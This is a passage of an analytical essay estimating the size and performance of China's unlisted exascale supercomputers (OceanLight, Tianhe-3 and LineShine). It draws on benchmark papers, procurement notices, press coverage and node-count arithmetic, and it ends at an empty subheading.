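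The turbine simulation is the only job in the table with a published FP64 rate. It ran at 115.8 petaflops, 14 per cent of the peak of the nodes it used. The processor's limited memory bandwidth is a likely reason. Dividing a processor's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it fetches to stay busy. Liang and colleagues put this at 3.3 for the processor in Japan's Fugaku and 9.6 for Nvidia's A100. The same division gives about 46 for the SW26010-Pro. The 100-qubit circuit simulation reuses its data enough to keep such a processor busy, but fluid simulations generally don't.

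None of these runs shows OceanLight performing at one exaflops in FP64. The main evidence that it can is its calculated peak and the anonymous source's Linpack score of 1.05 exaflops. The FP32 result adds some support, because the processor uses the same arithmetic units for both formats, and the quantum-circuit program kept them 80 per cent busy across more than 100,000 nodes.

Runs on this scale are often brief demonstrations. Fu and colleagues timed 50 steps of their simulation to measure its speed. To study the turbine flow itself, they used 2,000 nodes, about 2 per cent of the machine, for 40 hours. Record runs are therefore good evidence of OceanLight's size but not of its everyday use.

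### How many nodes the whole machine has

Possibly none of these jobs used every node. Writers at The Next Platform suspected in 2022 that OceanLight was considerably larger than 105 cabinets. Because they "like base 2 numbers", they proposed 160 cabinets, which would hold 163,840 nodes and have a peak of just under 2.3 exaflops, or 120 cabinets with a peak of 1.72 exaflops. They called both figures hunches.

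Data Center Dynamics repeated the larger figure and called it a rough estimate, but mistakenly listed the new processor at 3.06 teraflops, which is the old processor's rating. At that rating, 160 cabinets would reach only 0.5 exaflops.

The BaGuaLu paper seemed to suggest that the machine was bigger. It said the system could handle models of up to 174 trillion parameters, which The Next Platform could not explain. Assuming that 14.5 trillion parameters filled 96,000 nodes, The Next Platform calculated that even 160 cabinets and a shorter number format would allow only about 50 trillion.

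The 174-trillion-parameter model could probably fit on the 96,000 nodes the team already had. Those nodes have 9.2 petabytes of memory between them, or 53 bytes per parameter, and training commonly takes around 16 bytes per parameter plus some working space.

The Next Platform raised its estimate to an FP64 peak of 2.5 exaflops in 2023, after a conference programme announced a mixed-precision result of 5 exaflops on 40 million cores. It halved the announced result to get this figure, and added that a machine of 200 cabinets could reach 3 exaflops. But according to the chip ratings in the same article, the SW26010-Pro is four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64. Forty million cores make about 102,600 nodes, which have an FP16 peak of 5.7 exaflops, so the announced result needs no additional hardware.

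The evidence against 160 cabinets is better. Liang and colleagues describe their 101,400 nodes as the "full system", and Duan and colleagues use nearly the same words for 101,800. Neither figure can be the exact total, because the quantum-circuit team had already used more nodes. With so many processors, some are probably always broken or reserved, so "full system" likely means everything available that day, but researchers would not use it for 100 cabinets out of 160.

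A separate estimate comes from Fu and colleagues, who ran the turbine simulation on 350,000 managing cores and describe this as 60 per cent of the machine. At six managing cores per processor, the job used about 58,300 nodes, so the whole machine would have roughly 97,000. The margin of error is wide because 60 per cent is a round number. The same job would have used only 36 per cent of a 160-cabinet machine.

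Fu and colleagues also give the entire system's theoretical peak as 1.5 exaflops. *PWDFT-SW* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on simulating materials, still gave the same total in its April 2025 version. If the figure is correctly rounded, the machine has about 103,000 to 110,000 nodes.

The figure of 108,960 nodes in the SC21 slides raises the lower end of that range. This puts OceanLight at about 109,000 to 110,000 nodes, with a peak of 1.53 to 1.55 exaflops. At 1,024 nodes per cabinet, it fills at least 107 cabinets. China could have added nodes since without telling the scientists who use the machine, but these papers contain no sign of it.

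### A debunking and a new machine

In mid-2022, Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* reported that the claim about OceanLight's FP64 performance had been "largely debunked" because the scientists had lowered the precision of their calculations for the Gordon Bell Prize. But Liu and colleagues' abstract and table of performance attributes both label the 4.4 exaflops as mixed precision, not FP64, and the 1.2 exaflops as single precision (FP32). The anonymous source's claim about FP64 concerned a different program, Linpack, so the precision of a quantum simulation has no bearing on it.

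The same article contrasts the 4.4 exaflops with a newer figure of 5.3 "AI" exaflops and concludes that the developers' numbers are unreliable, but the two figures measure different things. The newer figure is almost certainly a theoretical peak, because BaGuaLu's 96,000 nodes multiplied by the FP16 peak of 55.3 teraflops per node gives 5.3 exaflops. The 4.4 exaflops is a speed that a program reached. Tom's Hardware also wrote that the scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, but the model they ran had 14.5 trillion.

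A year later, a Tom's Hardware article about the turbine simulation, *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores*, described the part of OceanLight that had run the job as a new machine. It gave the machine 49,230 nodes and called OceanLight its predecessor. The article explained that the builders had kept the old processor and increased the number of processors, although 49,230 is less than half of the 107,520 that OceanLight's users had reported two years before. It also stated that there was no word on whether the simulation used FP64, which the preprint by Fu and colleagues specifies.

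Even the node count was slightly wrong. It evidently came from dividing 19.2 million cores by the 390 on each processor. But Fu and colleagues counted only the compute cores, and each processor has 384 of those, so the job ran on exactly 50,000 nodes. They also report 300,000 parallel processes, which confirms the figure at six per node. The error is only about 1.5 per cent, but it shows that a core count is useful only if the reader knows which cores it includes.

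### Who runs it, and where

The papers indicate fairly clearly that the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi operates OceanLight. Its scientists co-wrote the quantum-circuit, turbine and climate papers and the one by Liang and colleagues. Press coverage has been less reliable. In 2022 Tom's Hardware credited both the machine and BaGuaLu to the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology. That center designed the processor, but The Next Platform does not include it in its list of institutions for the BaGuaLu paper.

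In late 2023 Tom's Hardware correctly named the Wuxi centre but wrote that it had launched the machine "earlier this year", a date two years too late. prog.world's *SW26010 Pro with 13.8 teraflops*, which follows that report closely, repeated the wrong year and wrongly placed the operator in Changsha.

The machine's location is harder to establish. The Next Platform places it at the Wuxi centre, the natural assumption because TaihuLight is there. The other candidate is Qingdao, a port about 500 kilometres to the north. That claim apparently originated in HPCwire's report on Kahaner's talk at SC21.

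The authors' affiliations are some evidence that OceanLight is in Qingdao. Liang and colleagues include members of a national marine science laboratory in the city, and Duan and colleagues include members of Qingdao's Laoshan Laboratory and a local technology company. Oceanographers would work on a climate model wherever the computer was. It is more surprising that computer scientists at marine laboratories co-wrote papers on quantum magnets and, in the case of Jiang and colleagues, on silicon and graphene. Their laboratories may host the machine, or they may only have paid for time on it. The quantum-circuit paper, however, has no author from Qingdao.

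The application papers establish OceanLight's peak performance to within a few per cent, but they don't show which of two cities it is in. Supercomputer users log in over a network, so an author's affiliation shows who had access but not where the machine is. The Wuxi centre could also operate a machine in another city.

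## Benchmark results published as papers but missing from the rankings

Between November 2021 and November 2023, Chinese teams ran four standard benchmarks on OceanLight, each of which has a public ranking like the Top500. The teams presented their scores at research conferences, but OceanLight appears in none of the rankings. The table compares each score with the ranking published closest to it in date. One GTEPS is a billion network connections followed per second.

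| Benchmark | Presented | Nodes | OceanLight's score | Leader on the nearest list | Rank OceanLight would have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG | November 2021 | 108,960 | 5.91 petaflops | Fugaku, 16.0 petaflops | 2nd |
| Graph500, breadth-first search | April 2022 | 103,912 | 180,792 GTEPS | Fugaku, 102,955 GTEPS | 1st |
| Graph500, shortest paths | November 2022 | 103,158 | 7,638 GTEPS | Pengcheng Cloudbrain-II, 12,448.5 GTEPS | 2nd |
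| HPL-MxP | November 2023 | about 105,000 | 5 exaflops | Frontier, 9.95 exaflops | 2nd |

### HPCG

HPCG solves equations on a three-dimensional grid. Each equation links the unknown at one point only to those at its nearest neighbours, as in many simulations of heat or fluids. The score depends mainly on memory speed.

Zhu and colleagues ran six processes on each node, 653,760 in all, and reached 5.91 petaflops. That is 0.4 per cent of the nodes' peak, while Fugaku reaches 3 per cent because its processor has far more memory bandwidth relative to its speed. OceanLight would still have ranked second in 2021, behind Fugaku and ahead of Summit, which scored 2.93 petaflops (TOP500, 2021). Two years later the same score would have placed third, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2023).

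The benchmark's organisers also keep a complete list, which includes submissions that never reached the Top500. OceanLight cannot have been on that list either. HPCG (2021) notes that Fugaku's 16 petaflops about equalled the combined score of the next 15 systems, which would have been at least 18.7 petaflops if OceanLight had been among them.

Zhu and colleagues then solved the same kind of problem without following all of HPCG's rules. The benchmark requires a program to store every coefficient of the equations in memory, but on a regular grid the program can use the grid's pattern instead. This raised the speed to 27.6 petaflops, which is higher than Fugaku's official score but cannot be compared with it, because Fugaku's operators had to follow the rules.

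### Graph500

Graph500 tests how fast a computer can run a breadth-first search of a huge random network. The program starts at one point, visits all its neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on. This takes almost no floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can convert a Graph500 score into flops.

*Scaling Graph Traversal to 281 Trillion Edges with 40 Million Cores* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that OceanLight searched a network of 281 trillion connections in an average of 1.55 seconds. RIKEN, which operates Fugaku, had used all 158,976 of that machine's nodes on a network an eighth as large. Fugaku led the Graph500 list before the OceanLight paper (Graph500, 2021) and the one after it, although OceanLight's score was 1.75 times as high. OceanLight would still have led in June 2023, when Graph500 listed Fugaku at an improved 137,096 GTEPS.

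In Graph500's shortest-paths test, a computer finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point, with each connection assigned a length. *Scaling Graph 500 SSSP to 140 Trillion Edges* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reported a result on OceanLight that was 3.7 times the performance of the "current top one" on the list. That ratio fits a comparison with the Tianhe prototype that took first place in June 2021 with 2,054 GTEPS. OceanLight would still have led the June 2022 list, where the top score was 3,871 GTEPS, about half its own. It would have come second on the next list, published on 16 November 2022, the day the team presented its paper at the same conference. Another Chinese machine, Pengcheng Cloudbrain-II, took first place on that list with 12,448.5 GTEPS.

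### HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version of Linpack, uses Linpack's scoring formula, according to *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025). Lockwood notes in *HPL MxP* that the final correction to FP64 accuracy takes hardly any of the time in very large runs, so the score mainly measures low-precision speed.

*5 ExaFlop/s HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presented the OceanLight result at SC23 in Denver. That month's TOP500 list for HPL-MxP ranks Frontier first and Finland's LUMI second with 2.35 exaflops, less than half of OceanLight's score.

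Peng (2023), in the South China Morning Post article *New Sunway*, adds that the machine has over 41 million cores and can maintain over 85 per cent of its peak "in regular operation". The percentage is right for this benchmark. Forty-one million cores make about 105,000 nodes, with a combined FP16 peak of 5.8 exaflops, and the benchmark result of 5 exaflops is 86 per cent of that. But regular operation can be far less efficient, since the turbine simulation reached only 14 per cent of the peak of the nodes it used, so the article's claim is wrong.

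### Node counts

These runs are better evidence of OceanLight's size than most applications, because a benchmark team wants the highest score and uses every node it can get. A scientific team chooses the number of nodes to suit its problem, like the 50,000 in the turbine simulation.

The scores can also be used to check the node counts. Each node can fetch 307 gigabytes per second from memory, and Zhu and colleagues report that their program used 73 per cent of this bandwidth in a small test. Its main step does 0.226 operations per byte. Multiplying these figures by 108,960 nodes gives 5.5 petaflops, within about 7 per cent of the published 5.91. A machine half the size could not have reached that score even if it had used all its memory bandwidth. The graph search sets a looser limit, because a plain list of its 281 trillion connections would fill 3.1 petabytes, about a third of OceanLight's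 memory. Both checks rely on the teams' own figures, and no ranking organiser examined the results, so the checks show that the papers are consistent but don't independently confirm the results.

The counts range from 103,158 to 108,960 nodes, and the arithmetic of the breadth-first search suggests one reason. OceanLight's nodes are in groups of 256, called supernodes, with faster connections inside each group than between groups. Cao and colleagues arranged their processes in a rectangular grid and assigned each row to a supernode. A rectangular grid needs the same number of nodes from every supernode. All four of their larger runs factor accordingly:

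- 10,750 nodes = 43 supernodes × 250
- 21,758 nodes = 86 supernodes × 253
- 60,240 nodes = 240 supernodes × 251
- 103,912 nodes = 419 supernodes × 248

The likely explanation is that some supernodes had a few broken or reserved nodes. If the worst supernode had only 248 available, the team had to leave eight idle in each of the others. The 419 supernodes would hold 107,264 nodes, so the largest run probably left more than 3,000 unused. The node count for the shortest-paths run does not factor this way, and Wang and colleagues may have arranged their nodes differently.

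The HPCG run needed at least 426 supernodes. If these are all full, OceanLight has at least 109,056 nodes, which agrees with the estimate from the application papers. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes the machine as having 102,400 nodes, or exactly 400 supernodes. That is too low for the whole machine, because all four benchmark teams had used more, but it could be the part available to users at the time.

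### The missing Linpack score

None of this work includes an FP64 Linpack score, which OceanLight would need for a place on the Top500. The HPL-MxP result allows a rough estimate of that score. Fugaku scored 4.5 times as high on HPL-MxP as on Linpack, and its processor, like OceanLight's, has an FP16 peak four times its FP64 peak. Dividing OceanLight's HPL-MxP score of 5 exaflops by 4.5 gives 1.1 exaflops, close to the anonymous source's figure of 1.05.

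The ratio of HPL-MxP to Linpack scores varies even between similar machines. LineShine's ratio of 3.6 would give OceanLight a Linpack score of 1.4 exaflops, which is implausibly high because it is more than 90 per cent of OceanLight's peak. A machine's network also affects the two scores differently, because Linpack includes pivoting, a step that makes the nodes exchange more data, and HPL-MxP does not. But OceanLight would score below one exaflops on Linpack only if its ratio were above 5, which is higher than either comparison machine's. The HPL-MxP paper is therefore better evidence of FP64 exascale performance than the application papers, though it can't replace a Linpack run.

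The researchers may have left Linpack out simply because programmers have tuned it for decades and conference reviewers want new methods. But engineers on other exascale machines have published papers about their Linpack runs, and a team that could run HPL-MxP on 41 million cores could surely have run Linpack too.

### Who allowed publication

Somebody at the Wuxi centre must have agreed to these runs, because a job on more than 100,000 nodes leaves almost none for anyone else. Cao and colleagues skipped a full search for the best settings because of "budget concerns", so machine time was evidently scarce. Wanwang Yin, whom they list at the Wuxi centre, was an author of all four pieces of work. Other authors worked at the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, which designed the processor. If the 2021 presentation had broken the centre's rules, the centre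 could have refused time for the later runs or kept its staff off the papers.

In *Scalability and efficiency challenges for the exascale supercomputing system* (2023), He, Chen and colleagues, who worked on the software of a "Sunway exascale prototype system", described its operating system, storage software and debugging tools. The prototype is almost certainly OceanLight, since the article covers programs that run on tens of millions of cores.

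It is less clear whether anyone above the centre approved the paper. Cao and colleagues acknowledge money from a national research programme, but the grant number dates from 2017, before the machine existed. The acknowledgement shows that the state paid for the research but doesn't establish whether an official cleared the paper.

The Graph500 lists are the best evidence that somebody had forbidden ranking entries for this machine in particular. Other Chinese machines joined Graph500 in this period, including Pengcheng Cloudbrain-II in 2022 and a supercomputer in Wuhan in 2023. TaihuLight was still second on the breadth-first list in mid-2022, with a score from earlier work that Yin and Wenguang Chen of Tsinghua University had co-written. Both also co-wrote the OceanLight search paper. The OceanLight result beat the world leader by 75 per cent and, according to the paper, met the benchmark's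 specification in full. When another Chinese university took first place, it celebrated on its website (Zhang, 2022, *Graph Computer DepGraph Broke World Record for Graph Processing Performance Again*). It is hard to see why the OceanLight team would have passed up the same publicity unless the operator, or someone above it, had objected.

Even if a rule allowed papers but not ranking entries, the motive would remain unclear. China may have wanted foreign governments to know about the machine without making an official declaration that could provoke sanctions. The teams did present three of the four results at the main American supercomputing conference, and Lin and colleagues put "5 ExaFlop/s" in their title. Zhu and colleagues had shown the machine's node count and processor design at the same conference two years before Peng wrote that China had "unveiled" a secret machine.

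insideHPC's *Exascale in China?* (2022) reports nearly the opposite suspicion, that China had been hiding its true capabilities. Four benchmark results in two years would be a strange way to do that. Concealment fits only the Linpack score and the power consumption, which are missing from all this work.

Ordinary academic incentives mostly explain why these results were published. SC is the leading conference in the field, so scientists would want to present there whatever their government thought. The Tsinghua group had been publishing papers on graph searches on Sunway machines since 2017, when China was still entering the Top500. Most of the Cao paper is about how to divide a network among processors, and Zhu and colleagues call their benchmark a "test-drive experience" for scientific programs.

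Evidence about timing and clearance could show whether the government was sending a message or scientists were simply pursuing their careers. If the government was sending a message, publication might follow new export controls or diplomatic disputes, and state media would probably repeat the figures. Officials might release facts that matter more to rival governments than to reviewers, such as the Linpack score. If scientists were pursuing their careers, the results should appear when conferences meet and contain what reviewers need. So far the pattern looks like scientists pursuing their careers. All four results appeared at annual conferences, and Cao and colleagues date their search to 2021, well before the conference in April 2022. The government could still have been signalling by letting scientists publish and counting on foreigners to read the papers. An author's account of who cleared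 the text and what that person removed would be more useful than another benchmark score.

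## Processor papers, purchase notices and the size of Tianhe-3

Scientists have repeatedly published runs on more than 100,000 OceanLight nodes. Outsiders know of no comparable run on Tianhe-3, so they have to estimate its size from the speed of one processor and a guess at the number of processors. For years they had only rumours to base that guess on. An April 2026 paper stated the number, but the paper's node count doesn't match its figure for the machine's peak performance.

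### The MT-3000

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the Chinese military university that built all the Tianhe machines, described its MT-3000 processor in two papers in 2022. The first was published in May, and The Next Platform reprinted its abstract. The second, *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), explains how to write software for the chip. One of its co-authors worked at the University of Leeds, and Britain's Royal Society paid for part of the work.

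The MT-3000 does two jobs that Tianhe-2 divided between separate chips. It has 16 general-purpose cores, which run Linux at 2.0 gigahertz. The remaining cores run at 1.2 gigahertz without an operating system and do nearly all the arithmetic. They form 96 groups, in each of which one control core sends the same instruction to 16 accelerator cores. An accelerator core has three arithmetic units that each complete two operations per cycle. The peak of the accelerator cores is therefore:

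1,536 cores × 3 units × 2 operations × 1.2 billion cycles per second = 11.06 teraflops

Fang and colleagues give 11.6 teraflops in FP64 for the whole chip, so the control cores and general-purpose cores presumably supply the remaining half a teraflops. At the efficiency they report, 45.4 gigaflops per watt, a chip at full speed draws about 256 watts.

The Next Platform thought the 11.6 teraflops was a Linpack score. A single chip reaches 90.1 per cent of its peak on Linpack, so the peak would be 12.87 teraflops. The control and general-purpose cores would have to supply 1.8 teraflops of that, but The Next Platform credits the general-purpose cores with only about 0.14. NUDT's prototype also contradicts this reading. It had 1,024 nodes with one chip each and a peak of 11.88 petaflops, or 11.6 teraflops per chip, and it reached about 80 per cent of its peak on Linpack.

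These figures and a machine's chip count are enough to calculate its peak performance, its memory (128 gigabytes per chip) and the minimum power it needs at full speed. The papers don't give a chip count for any machine larger than the prototype. Fang and colleagues write that their software runs on an "exascale prototype system", but that could be the 1,024-node prototype, which has only about a hundredth of exascale performance.

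The clock rate of the chips in the finished machine is also uncertain. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives an FP32 peak of 4.05 teraflops, apparently for a quarter of the chip. At 1.2 gigahertz, a quarter should reach 5.5 teraflops, because each arithmetic unit can handle two FP32 numbers at once. The team's chips may have run more slowly than the design allows, or some other limit may explain the lower figure.

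The Next Platform found the two papers only in February 2024, 21 months after the first appeared. It said that finding them requires searching for "MT-3000" instead of "Matrix-3000", another name for the same processor.

### A purchase notice in Tianjin

In 2023 a buyer who needed computer time for wind simulations published a notice explaining why there would be no competing bids. The Next Platform printed a translation that December. The buyer wanted 360,000 node hours on a Chinese computer with MT-3000 processors, and wrote that only the supercomputing centre in Tianjin could provide them. The centre had the old Tianhe-1A and a "new generation" Tianhe, which included an "E-level" (exascale) "verification system".

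This is good evidence that there were MT-3000 nodes in Tianjin. Someone who wanted to avoid a tender might exaggerate the lack of other suppliers, but would have no obvious reason to invent the processor.

The notice is much weaker evidence of the machine's size. A job on 1,000 nodes would use up 360,000 node hours in 15 days, and one on 110,000 nodes in a little over three hours. The term "verification system" could also refer to either a full exascale machine or a small one built to test the design.

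### Tianhe Xingyi in Guangzhou

On 6 December 2023 the supercomputing centre in Guangzhou unveiled a machine called Tianhe Xingyi. The centre's director, Yutong Lu, said it outperformed Tianhe-2 in CPU computing, networking, storage and applications, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out new-generation supercomputer* (2023). The centre published no benchmark results.

Many people have since assumed that Tianhe Xingyi is Tianhe-3. On the day of the announcement, The Next Platform guessed that Xingyi used the MT-3000 and called this "our own extrapolation". Two months later it wrote that Xingyi was very likely the nickname of Tianhe-3, and that its earlier chart had wrongly placed Tianhe-3 in Tianjin. Lockwood lists the two names as one "exascale-class" machine that uses the MT-3000 "in an unknown quantity". Data Center Dynamics treated them as separate machines and described Tianhe-3 as still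 unannounced. Some readers of The Next Platform also objected. One commented that the real Tianhe-3 was "far north" and that the Guangzhou machine was a tenth of its size.

The best evidence against the identification is a seminar notice from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Guangzhou centre's branch office co-organised the seminar, and the centre's deputy director gave the welcome speech. The notice, *新壹代國產超算系統「天河星逸」宣講及培訓會* (2024), gives the first phase of Tianhe Xingyi an FP64 peak of 30 petaflops, or 3 per cent of an exaflops. Each node has 64 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory.

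Thirty petaflops is also less than a third of the 100.7 petaflops that TOP500 lists for the upgraded Tianhe-2, although press reports had said that the new machine doubled Tianhe-2's performance. The Next Platform considered even a doubling, to about 200 petaflops, too low for an exascale machine, and suspected that something had been lost in translation. Something had been lost, but the true figure was lower than 200 petaflops. The original Chinese report, *国家超算广州中心发布新一代国产超算系统* (Ma, 2023), specifies "general-purpose CPU" computing power, and its word for the increase can mean either doubled or multiplied.

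Tianhe-2 gets most of its speed from accelerators. Each of its 17,792 nodes has two ordinary 12-core Intel processors. Together, these processors supply only about 7.5 petaflops, at 8 operations per cycle and 2.2 gigahertz. A new machine with 30 petaflops of CPU performance would have four times that, so the announcement and the seminar notice can both be right.

The announcement also makes it unlikely that the first phase used the MT-3000. About 2,600 of these chips would be enough for 30 petaflops, but their general-purpose cores would contribute less than 0.4 petaflops, which the centre could hardly have described as an increase over Tianhe-2's CPUs. The node description alone doesn't rule out the MT-3000, because four of the chips would have exactly 64 general-purpose cores and 512 gigabytes of memory.

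The centre completed a second phase in 2025. HKUST's *新一代國產超算系統「天河星逸」二期升級宣講會* (2025) offered visitors trial hours on "CPU or GPU" and announced a talk by a physicist who had trained an AI model on the machine's GPUs, but it gives no performance figures. The upgrade may have made the machine much faster, but it came too late to explain reports of an exascale computer in 2021.

The TOP500's June 2025 record of the Guangzhou centre's machines did not include Tianhe Xingyi, although a computer with a 30-petaflops peak would have qualified easily. Some of the Chinese machines missing from the TOP500 are evidently ordinary.

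### One design at several sites

These sources place the MT-3000 in Tianjin, and perhaps in Changsha, where NUDT is based. They contain no good evidence that it was ever in Guangzhou. NUDT's *Tianhe supercomputer tops GreenGraph 500 Big Data and Small Data ranking* (2024) mentions Tianhe systems in Tianjin and Changsha but none in Guangzhou. This is only weak evidence against Guangzhou, because the announcement was about machines that had won a ranking.

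The Changsha centre has an upgraded Tianhe with an FP64 peak of 200 petaflops and a maximum power draw of 8 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Changsha supercomputing center launches 200 petaflops Tianhe supercomputer*. The report says the machine uses "new-generation technology" from NUDT but doesn't name the processor. If the processor is the MT-3000, the machine has about 17,000 of them.

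Tianjin is therefore the most likely home of Tianhe-3. Kahaner's 2021 talk led some outlets to place it in Tianjin and others in Guangzhou. The Guangzhou claim probably lasted because Tianhe-2 is there and the timing of Xingyi's arrival seemed to support it.

### Working backwards from a rumour

The early estimates of Tianhe-3's performance did not include a processor count. The latest and highest was a rumoured peak of 2.05 exaflops, with 1.57 exaflops on Linpack.

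In February 2024 The Next Platform used the newly found processor papers to design a machine that would fit the rumour. With 256 chips per cabinet, it arrived at 625 cabinets and 160,000 chips, which would have a peak of 2.06 exaflops at 12.87 teraflops per chip. But it derived the chip count from the rumoured speeds, so the count is not evidence for them. At the correct peak of 11.6 teraflops per chip, the same machine would reach only 1.86 exaflops.

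The number of cabinets is also doubtful. The Next Platform wrote that the prototype had eight cabinets, but eight cabinets of 256 chips would hold 2,048, twice as many as the prototype had. Either the prototype filled four cabinets or each cabinet held 128 chips. If each held 128, Tianhe-3 would take up twice as much floor space.

### The reactor-steel paper

*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the first known paper with a node count for the whole machine. It studies how the steel vessel around a nuclear reactor becomes brittle over decades as neutrons knock its atoms out of place. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how the atoms rearrange, divided the vessel into small blocks, simulated each one separately, and tested the program on four Chinese supercomputers.

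They describe Tianhe-3 as a machine with "more than 110,000 nodes" and a theoretical FP64 peak of 1.6 exaflops. Each node has one MT-3000, which they rate at up to 11.5 teraflops. These three numbers do not fit together:

- 110,000 nodes × 11.5 teraflops = 1.27 exaflops
- 1.6 exaflops ÷ 11.5 teraflops = about 139,000 nodes
- 1.6 exaflops ÷ 110,000 nodes = 14.5 teraflops per node

The same conversion gives the number of MT-3000 nodes that each of the competing estimates would need.

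| Date and origin | Peak, exaflops | Linpack, exaflops | Basis | Nodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021, anonymous source | 1.3 | "exascale" | Unnamed informant | 113,000 |
| November 2021, Kahaner | 1.7 | 1.3 | Conference talk | 148,000 |
| November 2023, The Next Platform | 2.05 | 1.57 | Rumour | 178,000 |
| April 2026, Han and colleagues | 1.6 | – | Statement by users | 139,000 |

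The simplest explanation is that "more than 110,000" means about 139,000, though few people would use that phrase for a number a quarter higher. The finished machine could instead have faster chips, but they would need to run at about 1.5 gigahertz, a quarter above the published clock rate, and Han and colleagues give 11.5 teraflops as the maximum. The 1.6 exaflops could also include nodes of a different type, such as a separate section with GPUs, but the paper mentions none.

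I would be more inclined to suspect the team's sources, if only because of their OceanLight figures.

Han and colleagues' figure of 107,520 nodes for OceanLight matches the size of the 2021 quantum simulation, although a benchmark team used 108,960 nodes that same year, so they probably copied their description of the machine from earlier publications. If they did the same for Tianhe-3, the node count and the peak could come from different documents or from different stages of construction. The rumoured Linpack score of 1.57 exaflops also rounds to 1.6, so someone may have mistaken it for the peak, though there is no direct evidence of that.

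If the node count is right and the stated peak is wrong, Tianhe-3 has a peak of about 1.3 exaflops, as the anonymous source said in 2021. But that source described the machine as using different processors, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. A peak between 1.3 and 1.6 exaflops fits the published evidence best. The rumoured 2.05 exaflops would take about 178,000 nodes, which is hard to reconcile with "more than 110,000".

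The difference between 110,000 and 139,000 nodes affects whether Tianhe-3 counts as an exascale machine on Linpack. NUDT's designers extrapolated an efficiency of 75 per cent for 100 cabinets. At that efficiency, a machine needs a peak of at least 1.33 exaflops to score one exaflops. Tianhe-3 would score about 0.95 exaflops with 110,000 nodes and 1.2 with 139,000. Both scores may be too high, because efficiency usually falls as a machine grows, and 100 cabinets hold at most 25,600 chips, far fewer than Tianhe-3 has.

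### What the runs demonstrate

Han and colleagues ran their program on 256 to 8,192 Tianhe-3 nodes. The 8,192 nodes have a combined peak of 94 petaflops and would make up about 7 per cent of a 110,000-node machine. The largest run would also have fitted on the Changsha machine, if that machine uses the MT-3000. The runs therefore do not confirm the size the paper gives for Tianhe-3.

However, a small run does not show that the machine is small. The same team used only 16,384 of OceanLight's nodes, about 15 per cent, although other teams have used more than 100,000. The team used every node of the two smaller computers in the study. Time on a whole exascale machine is probably harder to get.

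Lu and colleagues, who adapted the MT-3000 to run large language models, reveal even less about the machine's size. They call it the "Tianhe new-generation supercomputer" and give a peak and Linpack efficiency only for the 12-petaflops prototype. One of them is Depei Qian, the chief scientist who announced the targets for China's exascale machines in 2018. Qian presumably knows the size of Tianhe-3, but there was no need to state it in a paper about software.

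The paper by Lu and colleagues suggests a technical reason for the shortage of record runs. They put the chip's actual memory bandwidth at about 120 gigabytes per second, so it must perform about 97 operations per byte to run at full speed, twice as many as OceanLight's processor. They also write that scientists still use the machine mostly for traditional work such as simulating molecules.

### A supercomputer with one node

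Tianhe machines do appear on one specialised ranking, the Green Graph500, which ranks computers by how much graph searching they do per watt. TEDA's *Tianhe Supercomputer Tops World Ranking Again* (2025), a press release from a development zone in Tianjin, reports the new-generation Tianhe's twelfth first place on the list for large networks.

The winning entry is a single node. Graph500's *June 2021 Green* (2021) lists a "Tianhe Exa-node Prototype" in Tianjin with one node, 64 cores and a power draw of 185 watts. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) also lists one node with 64 cores, and its score and efficiency imply about 167 watts, roughly what a desktop computer uses. The node may not contain an MT-3000, since that chip has 16 general-purpose cores, not 64. The main Graph500 list gives an Intel processor for Tianhe-HNU, its Changsha entry.

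NUDT has entered much larger runs before. Its Tianhe-2 entry on the main Graph500 list used 8,192 nodes, about half the original machine. The newer entries let NUDT and the Tianjin centre advertise a world-leading supercomputer without revealing how big it is.

### How firmly each size is known

Descriptions of hardware in scientific papers often contain mistakes. Duan and colleagues, for example, write that OceanLight "precedes" TaihuLight, when OceanLight is the successor. Such mistakes matter little for OceanLight, because many teams have reported how many nodes they used, and the largest run alone accounts for 1.53 exaflops.

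Tianhe-3's processor is about as well documented as OceanLight's, but the processor count comes from one sentence in one paper. One of that paper's figures is wrong, and the estimated peak changes by a quarter depending on which one it is. The largest run the paper reports accounts for less than a tenth of an exaflops.

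## LineShine: comparing an early paper with the later official listing

Outsiders have no official figures to check their estimates of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 against. Such a check is possible for LineShine because scientists described its processor in a paper about ten months before the machine entered the Top500.

### A third computer in a paper about rocket engines

Researchers in Beijing and Osaka posted the paper *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* in August 2025. They simulated liquid oxygen and methane burning in a rocket engine, using neural networks to speed up the chemistry calculations. Their largest runs used 98,304 nodes of OceanLight and 73,728 of Japan's Fugaku. They also tested the program on a third computer, the "LS pilot system", which does not appear in the title or abstract.

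The pilot had 256 nodes with two LX2 processors each. Each LX2 package held two pieces of silicon, called dies, and some fast memory. Each die also had 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory outside the package. The cores had circuits for 8-by-8 matrix operations, which suggests 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle.

A reader also needed the number of cores and the clock rate to calculate the chip's peak. The flame paper gives no clock rate, and it misleadingly says the two processors in a node "collectively provide over 256 processing cores", when the true number is 608. It reports that the program reached 29.4 per cent of the pilot's peak, but doesn't state that peak, who owned the pilot or where it was.

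The flame paper never mentions LineShine, a name that was not yet public. The processor's name is the main evidence linking the two machines. The memory layout also matches the one Dongarra later described, and "LS" fits both LineShine and its Chinese name, Ling Sheng. According to Dongarra, a LineShine cabinet holds exactly 256 nodes, so the pilot was probably a single cabinet. The identification is fairly safe now, but it would not have been before details of LineShine were published.

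### Other papers before the listing

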